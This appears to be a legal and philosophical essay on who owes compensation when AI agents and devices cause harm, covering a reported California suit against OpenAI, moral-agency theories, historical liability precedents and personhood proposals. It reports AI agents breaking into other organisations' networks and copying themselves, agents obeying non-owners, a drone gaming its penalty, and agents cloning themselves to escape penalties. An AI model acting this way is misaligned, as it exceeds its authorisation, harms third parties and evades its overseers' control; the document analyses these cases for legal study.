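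Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that some legal experts think prosecutors would face an extremely high burden in a criminal case, since there is no evidence that anyone designed the models to break into other companies' networks. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not intending the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could.

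California's civil case doesn't depend on what the agents intended. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta also claims that OpenAI's own promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The complaint alleges, for example, that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a business practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if nobody meant it to. Florida made a similar accusation in June, when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for what the Florida Attorney General called "falsely assuring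 users" that ChatGPT was safe.

OpenAI developed the agents, ran them and controlled the test, so it can't pass responsibility to a separate owner or manufacturer. California's ban on blaming the machine may also stop the company from arguing that the agents acted on their own.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return any money or property it obtained improperly and give up the profits from the alleged violations. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total would depend on what the court counted as a violation. If it counted each of the 700 agents, OpenAI's two defendant organisations would owe $3.5 million between them. If it counted each person who had seen a misleading promise about safety, and there were a million such people, the two would owe $5 billion.

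Hugging Face is not a party to the case, so it would have to bring its own claim for the cost of dealing with the attack. Any restitution is more likely to go to customers who paid OpenAI because they believed what it said about safety.

OpenAI says that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have reported that their models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. These reports may help OpenAI show that the problem is hard to solve, but a failing can be careless even if it is common, as in *The T.J. Hooper*. The reports will also make it harder for the next developer to say that it could not have foreseen a similar break-in.

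## Whether a device could owe anything

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, but not the 700 or so agents that allegedly carried it out, presumably because the agents have no legal standing and no money. A legislature could give them both, so if machines are incapable of owing anything, it must be for a reason that legislation couldn't change.

### Breaking a fence and rebuilding it

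A device can cause a loss, carry out the repair or hold the money that pays for it. It could do all three and still not owe the repair.

Suppose a household robot backs into the neighbour's garden fence and flattens it. A contractor would charge €900 for a new one. A judge learns that the robot is good at carpentry and orders it to rebuild the fence. In practice the order would have to go to the owner, because a court cannot make the robot obey. The owner buys €350 of timber, pays a cleaner €150 to do the housework for three days and accepts about €100 of wear on the robot's motors. Even though the robot does all the work, the repair costs the owner about €600.

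A 17-year-old who had to rebuild the fence would lose three days of the summer holidays, but the robot would lose nothing, since it would have spent those days working for its owner anyway.

Someone can bear the cost of a repair without owing it, though. If the teenager's parents paid the contractor, they would be paying the teenager's debt. A better test of who owes the repair is whom the neighbour could pursue if it never came. If the robot breaks down before finishing the fence, the neighbour will go to the owner. And if the owner was careful, they owed nothing under English law, and the new fence was a favour from them.

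Giving the robot a bank card doesn't change this. If it hires the contractor and pays from an account the owner funded, it is like an employee using a company card.

### The argument against device debts

Put step by step, the argument that a device cannot owe repair runs:

1. A party owes repair only if it can grasp a demand for repair and answer it.
2. It owes repair only if it can have something of its own to give.
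3. It owes repair only if others can hold a default against it.
4. Every device fails at least one of these conditions.
5. So no device owes repair.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but "owes" can refer to a moral or a legal debt, and a condition for one may not apply to the other.

Three machines help to test the conditions: a thermostat, a current AI agent that reads its owner's email and pays bills from an account, and an imaginary machine with a mind like an adult human's, which feels pain, makes plans and regrets things. Infants and companies can both have legal debts, so any condition that either fails can't be necessary for owing something in law.

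### Grasping a demand and answering it

Unlike a thermostat, the AI agent can read the neighbour's letter complaining about the fence, look up the price of fence panels, apologise and offer €900. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine that does this is a moral agent, and some of them use criteria that are quite easy to meet.

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) defines an agent as anything that responds to its surroundings, can change its state without a stimulus and can change the rules by which it does so. It counts an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil. Floridi and Sanders imagine watching two agents, one human and one a machine, through a camera as the agents treat hospital patients and learn from the results. One kills a patient and the other cures one. The viewer can't tell which agent is the human, so Floridi and Sanders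 count both as moral agents.

Véliz (2021) explains in *Moral zombies* that Floridi and Sanders call an agent accountable if it is the source of a good or evil action, but responsible only if it also has the right mental states. In their sense, the robot that flattened the fence is accountable because it caused the loss. They don't conclude that it owes anyone compensation, and they accept that blaming it would be ridiculous.

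Their test also gives different results for different observers. One of their examples is a set of about 300 matchboxes filled with coloured beads, which learns to play noughts and crosses as someone adds or removes beads after each game. Someone who watches a series of games sees it improve and so sees an agent, while someone who can read the instructions for moving the beads sees only a fixed procedure. Likewise, the robot could be an agent to the neighbour but not to an engineer with access to its code. Whether the robot owes a debt shouldn't depend on who has read its code, though the test may still be a sensible way to describe machines.

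Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, requires more. She uses the traditional account of action, in which a mental state, including an intention to act, causes a movement that affects someone who can benefit or suffer. Computers meet every part of this except the mental state. Johnson thinks intentions come from freedom. For example, two men might have identical beliefs and desires about a woman they want to stop, but only one shoots her, because only he forms the intention.

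Johnson admits that this freedom is mysterious and that nobody can know whether an unpredictable computer is free in the way people are. This uncertainty is a reason to doubt that machines are moral agents, but it doesn't support her conclusion that they can never be. If the imagined machine had a mind like ours, it would presumably form intentions as we do.

Her account of who acts when a machine acts is more useful to the neighbour. When a landmine kills a child years after a war, its designer and the soldiers who laid it are part of what happened, though they never intended to kill that child. Johnson says the same of a program that learns for itself how to break into computers. Its designer and user can't foresee everything it will do, but they choose to take that risk when they release it.

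Véliz argues that machines lack the feeling that moral agency requires. She imagines a "moral zombie" that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. It couldn't be a moral agent, she argues, because nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without knowing what pain is like. A robot might offer to carry a tired person's shopping, but it would not care that the person's arms ached.

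Véliz also says that people can program an algorithm but can't persuade it with good reasons. This no longer describes how AI agents behave, since people now change what they do by arguing with them. She could still reply that an agent that feels nothing doesn't care about the arguments it responds to.

However, feeling may matter less for debts than for blame. Véliz cites psychopaths as evidence that intelligence doesn't guarantee moral understanding. But a psychopath who knocks down a neighbour's fence still owes the neighbour a new one, legally and, most people would say, morally.

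In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) proposes conditions for responsibility that don't include feeling. A party is fit to be held responsible if it can judge what is right and wrong and act on that judgement, has the information it needs to judge, and controls its choices. List thought that many AI systems at the time pursued goals but were still far from moral agency. An agent in 2026 can explain why someone who breaks a fence should mend it, but it is less certain whether it reliably acts on such judgements. Shapira and colleagues found that some of the agents they tested took instructions from people who were not their owners. An agent that pays anyone who writes a convincing letter does not understand which demands are justified.

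List thinks some companies already meet his conditions, because they have compliance departments and ethics committees, and outsiders can challenge their decisions and get reasons in reply. He argues in *Group Responsibility* (2019) that such a company's responsibility is its own and doesn't reduce to that of its members. A sceptic might object that only the members understand anything. List answers that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, and that a machine could do so by other means. But a company's reply to the neighbour normally comes from people who know what it's like to lose a fence, so the comparison gives less support than List suggests to the claim that a machine could be responsible.

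Infants clearly fail this condition, and nobody thinks a baby has a moral duty to pay for what it breaks. The law can still hold a young child liable. In the *Gabillet* case of 1984, a three-year-old fell off a makeshift swing while holding a stick, and the stick put out a playmate's eye. France's highest civil court held that the boy was the stick's keeper, and that judges did not have to ask whether he could understand what he was doing.

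English negligence law doesn't go that far, but it too judges conduct by an outside standard, as it did in the case of the farmer whose hayrick caught fire. List acknowledges a reviewer's suggestion that an AI system could therefore be legally responsible without being a moral agent, because a court could find that it had acted unreasonably without asking what it understood.

### Having something to give

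People with no money can still have debts. A student with an empty bank account who flattens the fence owes €900 and may have to pay it out of next year's wages. So the condition has to be that a debtor is able to own things, even if it owns nothing yet.

*The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (Kurki, 2019) treats legal personhood as a bundle of separate elements, which an AI system could have in various combinations. One element, *onerous* legal personhood, means being subject to legal duties and answerable for breaking them. It can exist without the ability to own property. Enslaved people in the United States were in this position, since courts could convict them of crimes although the law denied them property. A device with the same status could face a sanction such as being disabled, but Kurki points out that it could not be liable for damages unless it could also own something.

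It is easy to think that a machine comes closer to owning things as it becomes more autonomous. Kurki avoids this mistake by asking two separate questions:

- **Separateness:** are the assets and debts that the AI system controls distinct from its owner's?
- **Independence:** can it make binding decisions without anyone's supervision?

An investment bank's trading software is highly independent in practice, because it buys and sells faster than any human could approve. But every trade is in the bank's name, and the software has no funds of its own. A teenager with savings is in the opposite position, because her father can limit what she does with the money but his creditors can't take it.

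For a device to compensate a victim, it needs assets that are legally separate from its owner's. An AI agent with a payment account may pay hundreds of bills a month without asking anyone, but if its owner goes bankrupt, the owner's creditors will take whatever is in the account. Making the agent more capable wouldn't change that, but a statute letting it hold money in its own name would. Several writers have proposed ways to give machines such assets.

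A thermostat owns nothing and, under present law, can't acquire property, though infants and companies can. A baby, for example, can inherit a house and owe the bills that come with it, which a guardian pays out of the baby's money.

To meet a moral debt, the debtor must instead give up something of its own, whether or not the law recognizes it as such. An enslaved man who broke a friend's bowl could carve a new one in the evening. Legally his time belonged to someone else, but morally it was his, and he lost something by giving it up. The imagined machine would be in the same position. If it had plans for the weekend and spent the weekend on the fence instead, it would be making good the loss by giving up something of its own, whoever legally owned it. The household robot has no plans to give up, so only its owner loses anything by its three days of carpentry.

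### Holding a default against a machine

If a person refuses to pay a debt, others can think less of them, stop trusting them or take them to court. Losing respect and trust may be enough for a moral debt, but a legal debt requires a procedure that ends with the creditor getting something, or at least with consequences for the debtor.

Unlike a thermostat, which can only break down, an AI agent can arguably choose whether to comply with a duty, and so can default on one. Kurki describes a small hotel that has promised a suite to a family of four when a party of twelve asks for the whole building. The owner breaks the contract by moving the family to a hotel across the road at a 30% discount, and everybody gains. A business might want an AI manager that could do the same, so it would not always want one incapable of breaking a legal duty.

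A machine that weighs its options could also respond to penalties. Suppose a trading agent expects to make €10,000 from an illegal trade and has a one in five chance of getting caught. A €40,000 fine would cost it €8,000 on average, so it would still make the trade, but a €60,000 fine would cost it €12,000 on average and deter it. Kurki similarly argues that the threat of being disabled could deter an agent even if it doesn't care about its own survival, as long as it can recognise that it won't achieve its goals once it is switched off.

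In *Remedies for Robots* (2019), Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey show how penalising a device could go wrong. Engineers were training a drone to fly towards the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, they switched it off and carried it back. This looked like a penalty, but the drone learned to leave the circle when it was near the edge, because being carried was an easy way to get back inside.

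Lemley and Casey argue that legal remedies rely on assumptions about how people react that may not hold for robots. A robot takes damages into account only if it is designed to count them as a cost. A court can order a person to stop doing something, but applying such an order to a robot requires someone to change its code. The order is in effect addressed to that person or company, who may not know how to make the change without causing another problem.

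Writers who think machines could be fit for punishment often point to companies. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) quote several of these writers. Lawrence Solum observes that companies can be held criminally liable although they are not human. Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggest that punishing one AI system could teach others, if they are intelligent enough, just as companies take notice when another is punished.

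Véliz calls the punishment of robots "mere staging". Locking a robot in a cell wouldn't punish it, since it doesn't value its freedom. The comparison with companies doesn't fully answer this objection. A fine on a company affects people who mind, because it reduces what shareholders own and can lead to managers losing their jobs. Disabling the household robot would also affect someone who minds, because its owner would lose a €12,000 machine.

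Floridi and Sanders suggest modifying a harmful artificial agent, isolating it from the network or deleting it without a backup. These measures might protect future victims, but they don't compensate the person already harmed, which requires money or labour that the creditor can reach.

Identifying the debtor is also difficult in practice. The robot runs the same software as 49,999 others, and its owner can reset it and erase its memory of the fence. A company still owes its debts after replacing its entire staff, because a public register identifies it. A register could also identify robots, though it would be harder to decide which copy of a software agent was the debtor. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* takes account of this by treating only advanced and "suitably individuated" systems as candidates for personhood.

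### Which objections reach legal debts

The table gives the results for each party.

| Party | Can it grasp and answer a demand? | Can it have something of its own? | Can others hold a default against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Not under present law | No |
| AI agent with a payment account | It can answer, but philosophers dispute whether it understands | Not under present law | Only by changing it or switching it off |
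| Imagined machine with a mind like ours | Yes | Its time and effort, and property if the law allows | Morally yes, and in court if the law allows |
| Infant | No | Yes | Not morally, but creditors can claim against its property |
| Company | Yes, at least through its staff | Yes | Yes |

The objections about understanding, free will and feeling apply only to moral debts. They explain why it would be silly to resent the robot for flattening the fence, or to expect the robot to feel bound to rebuild it. They don't rule out a legislature making the robot a legal debtor, because infants can have legal debts without understanding them.

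The objections about property and default also apply to legal debts. A judgment for €900 is useless against a defendant that can't own €900 and nobody can sue. But the law creates these obstacles, and legislators could remove them. Some have reinforced them instead. Mukherjee and Chang cite statutes in Idaho and Utah that deny personhood to AI.

Understanding can still matter indirectly, because somebody has to receive the neighbour's letter and deal with it, as guardians do for infants. Similarly, List would allow AI systems in high-stakes settings only if they are fit to be held responsible themselves or have legal representatives who take on the responsibility, backed by assets or insurance if necessary. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that requiring "moral" AI asks too much, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking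 an AI system's quality. Da Silva seems to be right, at least about compensation. If a solvent representative has to pay for the fence, the neighbour is compensated equally well whether or not the robot has a conscience.

On Kurki's account, a legislature cannot make just anything a legal person. Infants qualify because their lives matter for their own sake. Something whose existence has no such value can qualify only if it can do certain things, such as obey legal duties or make contracts. It needn't have any inner experience of a contract, provided that the people it deals with can rely on it to adjust its behaviour. A capable AI agent might therefore qualify, but a thermostat could not. If a statute gave a thermostat €10,000 and declared it liable for burst pipes, Kurki would presumably say that the legal person was whoever managed the money.

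The household robot and the imagined machine would also need different kinds of legal status. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* distinguishes persons that the law creates, such as companies, from persons that it recognises because of what they already are, such as human beings. If the imagined machine existed, refusing to recognise it could be an injustice to it. Refusing to make the household robot a legal person would not wrong the robot, so the case for making it one has to rest on whether people like the neighbour would be better off.

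## Animals, ships and companies that have been made to answer for harm

Lawmakers have often directed claims for harm at targets other than free human beings, including oxen, enslaved people, cartwheels, ships and companies. These cases provide some evidence about whether victims gain from this approach. In most of them an owner ended up paying, but often no more than the value of whoever or whatever had done the harm.

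### The goring ox

In *Exodus 21*, a bull that gores a person to death must be stoned, and nobody may eat its meat. An owner who had no warning loses the bull but owes the victim's family nothing. An owner who knew that the bull gored people and failed to pen it up must die too, unless he pays whatever ransom is demanded. If one man's bull kills another's, the two owners sell the live bull and share the money and the carcass equally.

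The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 CE, made this sharing a rule about damages. According to Sefaria's *Mishnah Bava Kamma*, the owner of an ox with no record of goring pays half the damage, and only from the proceeds of selling that ox. Once the ox has gored three times, with a warning to the owner each time, it counts as forewarned, and the owner pays for all the damage out of his own property.

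Maimonides, a twelfth-century jurist, gives an example in *The Laws of Damage to Property*. An ox worth 20 zuz (silver coins) kills one worth 200, leaving a carcass worth 100. The goring ox's owner owes half the loss, which is 50 zuz, but can hand over the ox and pay nothing more, so the victim recovers only 20. This is still better for the victim than following Exodus literally, which would have the two owners split both the carcass and the money from selling the live ox. The goring ox's owner would then have finished with 60 zuz after starting with 20.

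The same rule applied when an animal injured a person, as Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Damages to Property* confirms. Hadran's *Bava Kamma 15* summarises the explanation in the Talmud, the main commentary on the Mishnah, that an unwarned owner should in theory owe nothing and that the half payment is a fine to encourage people to watch their animals.

### Surrender and the peculium in Roman law

Under Roman law, enslaved people owned nothing, and if they stole or damaged something, the victim could not sue them. The victim instead sued the master in a *noxal action*, and the master could either pay the damages or permanently hand over the enslaved person. *Book IV* of the *Institutes*, the emperor Justinian's sixth-century textbook, defends this choice on the ground that a slave's wrong should not cost the master more than the slave was worth.

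The master lost only an asset, while the enslaved person passed into the power of someone with a grievance against them, perhaps far from their family. The enslaved person could claim freedom by raising enough money to compensate the new master, which must have been hard for someone who could not legally own money.

Roman fathers could once surrender their children in the same way. The *Institutes* reject the surrender of children as inhuman but keep the surrender of slaves. *The Digest or Pandects* (1932), S. P. Scott's translation of Justinian's collection of legal writings, includes a comment that the main Roman statute on property damage put slaves in the same category as cattle.

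Owners of animals had the same choice between paying for the harm and surrendering the animal. Klausberger (2025) traces in *Actio de Pauperie* how the purpose of surrender changed. A law attributed to the Athenian statesman Solon required the owner of a dog that bit someone to deliver it to the victim with a collar and a cord, which gave the victim revenge but no money. Roman surrender probably began similarly, but jurists later saw it as a limit on what an innocent owner could lose.

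According to the *Digest*, the limit did not protect a master who knew about a slave's wrong and could have prevented it. He owed the full damages. Someone harmed by an animal sued whoever owned it at the time of the lawsuit, and the claim ended if the animal died before the case was properly under way.

A different limit applied to business debts. Masters often let enslaved people manage a fund called a *peculium*, which legally still belonged to the master. If a slave made a contract without the master's consent, the master owed whatever part of the money had gone to his own benefit, and the rest only as far as the fund would cover it. In an example from the *Institutes*, a slave borrows ten gold coins, pays five to the master's creditor and spends the other five elsewhere. The master owes the first five in any case, but the second five only if the fund contains enough. He could deduct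 anything the slave owed him from the fund before other creditors were paid.

Masters owed the whole debt if they had ordered the contract, or had put the slave in charge of a shop or ship and so invited people to deal with the slave. The *peculium* therefore protected masters mainly when nobody had good reason to rely on their credit.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, suggest giving machines a "digital peculium" of registered capital or insurance, modelled on the fund that Roman masters let enslaved people manage. This is reasonable as accounting, but the Roman peculium existed because the law denied enslaved people any property. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, warns that equating AI with oppressed humans risks trivialising the achievement of human rights. A robot loses nothing by changing hands, but an enslaved person could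 lose almost everything they cared about when a master surrendered them.

### The deodand

In medieval England, if an animal or object caused someone's death, it was forfeit to the Crown as a *deodand*, from the Latin for "to be given to God". The jury at the inquest valued it, and the owner usually paid that sum instead of giving it up. In theory the money went to charity, but the dead person's family had no right to it.

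Juries had to decide exactly what had killed the person. William Blackstone, who wrote the best-known eighteenth-century account of English law, explained that if a man climbed the wheel of a stationary cart and fell to his death, the owner forfeited only the wheel. If the cart was moving and ran him over, the owner lost the whole cart and its load.

Under English law, an object that caused a person's death could be forfeited to the Crown as a deodand, usually by paying a sum set by the inquest jury. For centuries these sums were mostly small. Railways changed this, because locomotives were expensive and could kill several people at once. After a train hit a landslip at Sonning in 1841, killing nine people, the jury set a deodand of £1,000. Parliament abolished deodands in 1846. In the same year it passed the Fatal Accidents Act, which let families claim compensation when someone's wrongful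 act or neglect caused a death. The amount depended on the family's loss rather than the price of a locomotive, but the family had to prove that someone was at fault.

### Ships

When a ship does damage, a victim can still bring an action *in rem*, meaning against a thing. The court arrests the ship, which then cannot leave port. Owners usually hurry to offer security, such as an insurer's written promise to pay, because an idle ship loses money every day. If nobody satisfies the claim, the court can sell the ship and pay the claimants from the proceeds. Leibo and colleagues explain that the procedure is useful because shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies, while the ship itself is within reach.

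If the owner stays away from court, the most the claimants can get from the ship is its sale price. In England, an owner who comes to court to defend the claim also becomes personally liable, so the claimants can pursue the owner's other property for any shortfall.

Shipowners can also separately limit what they pay. An American statute of 1851 lets owners who were not personally involved in the fault limit their liability to the value of the ship after the voyage, plus what they earned from carrying its cargo and passengers. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912, little was left except lifeboats. The U.S. Supreme Court let the ship's British owner use the statute in American courts, which could have limited its liability there to less than $100,000. The owner eventually settled for several times that amount.

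Most maritime countries now calculate the limit on a shipowner's liability from the ship's tonnage, under a 1976 treaty or later versions of it, so the limit doesn't fall if the ship sinks.

### Companies

A company is a legal person, so its debts are its own. In *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), a boot manufacturer had transferred his business to a company in which he owned nearly all the shares. The company failed, and the House of Lords ruled that he did not have to pay its creditors. Shareholders normally lose only what they invested, so a claimant can recover no more than the company owns, including any insurance.

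Owners can choose to keep the cap very low. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi hit a pedestrian. The taxi belonged to one of ten companies controlled by the same man, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance of $10,000. New York's highest court held that splitting a business in this way was not enough to make him personally liable. Chesterman notes that courts can disregard the separation between a company and its owners, or "pierce the corporate veil", when someone uses the company to commit fraud or injustice. But the pedestrian's first complaint did not allege enough to justify doing so.

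Unlike an ox or a ship, a company can keep earning after a judgment and pay the rest of its debt later. A company also has people who decide what it does, and Chesterman thinks the comparison with machines fails for this reason.

### A €12,000 robot and a €40 plug

The table applies each precedent to the visitor's €90,000 loss. It assumes that the robot could be sold for its full price of €12,000, although it would probably sell for less after knocking someone down a staircase. It also leaves out a rule, given by Maimonides, that generally denied payment to people hurt on the animal owner's land.

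| Precedent | Who became poorer | What capped the payment | What the visitor would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ox with no record of goring | Its owner | Half the damage, and never more than the ox was worth | €12,000 |
| Forewarned ox | Its owner | The damage itself | €90,000 |
| Noxal surrender | The owner, though an enslaved person who was surrendered suffered most | The value of the slave or animal | €12,000, in the form of the robot |
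| *Peculium* | The master | The fund, plus whatever the master had gained | Nothing, because it covered contracts and not injuries |
| Deodand | The owner | The value of the animal or object | Nothing, because the visitor survived |
| Arrested ship, absent owner | The owner | The sale price | €12,000, less the costs of the sale |
| Company | Its shareholders | The company's assets and insurance | Up to €90,000, if the company has it |

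Several of these rules therefore leave the visitor to bear about €78,000. The visitor still does better than under modern English law if the only possible defendant is a careful owner, who would owe nothing. A value cap makes strict liability easier to accept, because the owner can lose no more than the robot in any one accident.

Klausberger points out two weaknesses of letting owners cap their liability by surrendering the animal. The cap doesn't help the owner when a valuable animal causes minor damage, and it leaves the victim badly under-compensated when a nearly worthless animal does great harm. The robot that flattened a €900 fence illustrates the first weakness, since no sensible owner would hand over a €12,000 machine to avoid paying €900.

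Suppose a €40 smart plug, an adapter that lets an app switch an appliance on and off, overheats and starts a fire that does €250,000 of damage to the house next door. Capping liability at the plug's value would give the neighbours €40. If the fire also destroyed the plug, the Roman rule about dead animals would leave them with nothing.

A product's price has little to do with how much harm it can do. This mattered less when one ox killed another, because the two animals were often worth similar amounts, but it matters a great deal for cheap devices that control heat, locks or money. Capping liability at a device's value would also give manufacturers and owners almost no financial reason to make a €40 plug safer.

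The older rules at least removed the cap on what many blameworthy owners owed. An ox's owner who had been warned about the animal owed the full amount, as did a Roman master who failed to stop a slave from doing harm, and American shipowners lose their limit on liability if they were personally involved in the fault. An owner who had seen the robot lurch at the top of the stairs would be in much the same position.

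A manufacturer is more like the owner of a herd. Under Jewish law, if witnesses had warned an owner that one of his oxen had killed three times, but couldn't say which one, he had to guard them all. A company with 50,000 robots running the same firmware has even better reason to act on a warning about one of them.

### Whether the ship itself owes anything

Leibo and colleagues take the ship as a model for AI agents whose owners nobody can identify. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harms someone, there is nobody to sue. They would let courts treat the agent itself as a legal person, seize its operating funds and "arrest" its software. On this view, courts don't need to settle whether the agent is conscious, because they could arrest ships without anyone believing that ships were conscious.

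*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* gives a different reading of the same cases. It cites *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), in which the wine was the named defendant. The court had power to decide who should have the casks, and its decision bound everyone with an interest in them, including people the court could not find. It did not hold the casks responsible for anything. On this reading, suing a ship is also a way to reach property when its owner is missing, and it does not make the ship a person.

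Courts have disagreed about whether a ship is itself liable or merely stands in for its owner. In *The China* (1868), the law had forced a ship to take on a local pilot, whose mistake caused a collision. The U.S. Supreme Court held the ship liable, although it later decided that a shipowner was not personally liable at common law for the fault of such a pilot. Under American law, a ship could therefore be liable when its owner was not, which is hard to explain if the ship merely stands in for the owner. The House of Lords took the opposite view in *The Indian Grace (No. 2)* (1997). Cargo owners had won a small sum from a shipowner in India and then brought a much larger claim against a ship in England. The court refused to let them sue again because it considered the shipowner the real defendant in both cases.

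An arrested ship works more like a fund than a debtor, which favours the second reading. A person who has paid €12,000 of a €90,000 debt normally still owes €78,000. But when a court sells an arrested ship, the buyer takes it free of earlier claims, so nobody can pursue the ship for the balance.

Leibo and colleagues might answer that this is too much to require, since they regard personhood as a bundle of obligations that society can assemble as it likes. But the seizures they want don't require personhood. If a court can take control of wine whose owner is unknown, a legislature could let courts take control of an AI agent's bank account in the same way.

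The comparison with ships is also weak in practice, because arresting a ship puts pressure on an owner who wants it back, and an agent without an owner has nobody to offer security for its release. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent facing a penalty, unlike a ship, might clone itself and carry on under new credentials, much as dishonest directors close an indebted company and open another. Arresting one copy of the software would then achieve little, and the victim would have to rely on whatever money the court could freeze. Jewish law left the victim of an ownerless ox in a similar position, free to keep the animal if nobody else took it first.

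## Proposals to make devices legally liable, and the objections

To make the household robot itself pay for the visitor's fall, a legislature would have to decide who registers the robot, who puts money in its name, who can sue it and what happens when the money runs out. Supporters of such laws have given very different answers to these questions, and many objections concern the last one.

### Trustees and electronic persons

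Lawyers have discussed the idea since the 1980s. In papers published in 1983 and 1985, Willick suggested that a computer might count as a person for some legal purposes but not others, according to *AI as Legal Persons* by Novelli, Floridi and Sartor.

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI system could be a trustee. A trustee manages property for someone else's benefit and has to make good any loss that results from breaking the rules of the trust. One objection Solum considered was that an AI trustee that mismanaged the money would have nothing to pay with. He replied that insurance could cover the loss. This works quite well for a trust, because whoever sets it up can insist on insurance first, but the visitor who met the robot on the stairs had no chance to do that.

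In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study several ways of paying for harm done by robots. Under paragraph 59(f) of its resolution, the most sophisticated robots could eventually become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament didn't specify there how a robot would pay, but elsewhere in paragraph 59 it suggested compulsory insurance, with a fund for damage that the insurance doesn't cover. The money could come from a single fee when a robot goes on sale or from regular contributions. A registration number would link each robot to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up who had contributed and how much the fund would pay. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who contributed might receive limited liability in return.

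If a legislature combined all these options, the manufacturer could register the household robot and share the cost of the fund with the owner. The visitor would look up the robot's number, sue the robot and collect whatever the fund held. Limited liability could then prevent the visitor from recovering the rest from the manufacturer or the owner. Parliament only listed these options for study and never proposed combining them this way.

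More than 150 experts opposed electronic persons in an open letter to the Commission in April 2018. An expert group appointed by the Commission advised against them in 2019. Parliament itself changed its position in October 2020, stating in its resolution on the liability of AI operators that it was not necessary to give AI systems legal personality.

### Algorithmic corporations

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib have since worked out a much more detailed scheme in *How to Count AIs*. They begin with the difficulty of identifying which AI did something. In their example, set in 2030, a householder lets an AI agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and works with a group of cheaper models that examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without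 permission. The cheaper models no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems of identity. *Thin identity* means connecting what an AI did to a human who can answer for it. *Thick identity* means telling AI agents apart, so that a penalty affects the one that misbehaved. They illustrate the second problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever Betty does something wrong, and if Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if both twins are happy whenever either of them gets what she wants, the law has to penalise them together. The law may likewise need to treat 17 copies of an AI agent as one agent if they all pursue the same goal, and as 17 if they don't.

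Arbel and colleagues argue that solving the first problem and holding the human liable is not enough. They compare AI agents to the staff of a large shop. If an employee murders someone, the law may hold the employer liable for ignoring warning signs, but it also needs to deter the employee, who knew about the plan and could most easily have abandoned it. Likewise, an owner can't check every decision an AI agent makes without losing the time the agent was meant to save.

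Their solution is the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. It would work as follows:

1. The owners enter their names in a public register. Any later change of owner takes effect only when the register records it.
2. They give an AI manager a secret digital key. Whatever the manager signs with the key is legally the act of the A-corp.
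3. The manager issues limited certificates to other AIs. One certificate might allow an AI to look at network settings, and another might let it spend up to $100.
4. Anyone who deals with one of these AIs checks its certificate against the register, which takes a fraction of a second.
5. If something goes wrong, the victim sues the A-corp, and investigators trace the certificate back to the key and the owners.

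Nobody has to decide how many AIs were involved. The A-corp can't escape liability by arguing that one of them exceeded its instructions, because the AIs have no legal existence apart from it.

This deals with thin identity. Arbel and colleagues think thick identity will follow because AIs need money, above all to pay for computing power. Suppose one agent has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. The first would be foolish to give the second free use of its account. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect AI managers to share control mainly with AIs that have the same goals, and they expect A-corps whose managers choose badly to run out of money and close. The survivors should each behave like a single agent with stable goals, so the prospect of paying damages should make them more careful. This would work even if AIs feel nothing, as long as they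 change their plans when costs change. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which real language models respond to legal penalties.

The argument about thin identity is convincing, but the rest is a prediction about an economy that doesn't exist yet. A simulation can show that a model reacts to a penalty it knows about, but not that thousands of A-corps would sort themselves into groups of AIs with shared goals. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might take all of an A-corp's money as dividends and close the company, and an AI that expects this has little reason to protect the money.

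Owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. Courts could make them pay more if they gave the A-corp too little money, mixed its money with their own or used the A-corp for fraud. Owners would also remain liable for their own negligence. Arbel and colleagues would consider unlimited liability if experience showed that these exceptions were not enough. They also think the law should eventually require AI agents that deal with the public to operate through A-corps, because a pedestrian can't check a certificate before an accident.

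*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register that would treat AI agents as legal objects, without creating any new legal persons. Each agent would be tied to at least one identified person or company. Software would check each act against the agent's legal authority, which could be withdrawn. The table compares the three schemes.

| | Electronic person with a fund | Algorithmic corporation | Registered object |
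|---|---|---|---|
| Who stands behind it in the register? | Whoever contributes to the fund | Its human owners | The person or company responsible for it |
| Who provides the money? | The manufacturer, the owner or both | The owners at first, then its own earnings | Nobody, because it has no money of its own |
| Whom can a victim sue? | The robot, and perhaps others | The A-corp, and sometimes its owners | The person or company responsible for it |
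| What if the money runs out? | The victim bears the rest if the contributors have limited liability | The victim bears the rest unless a court makes the owners pay | The victim bears the rest if that person or company is insolvent |

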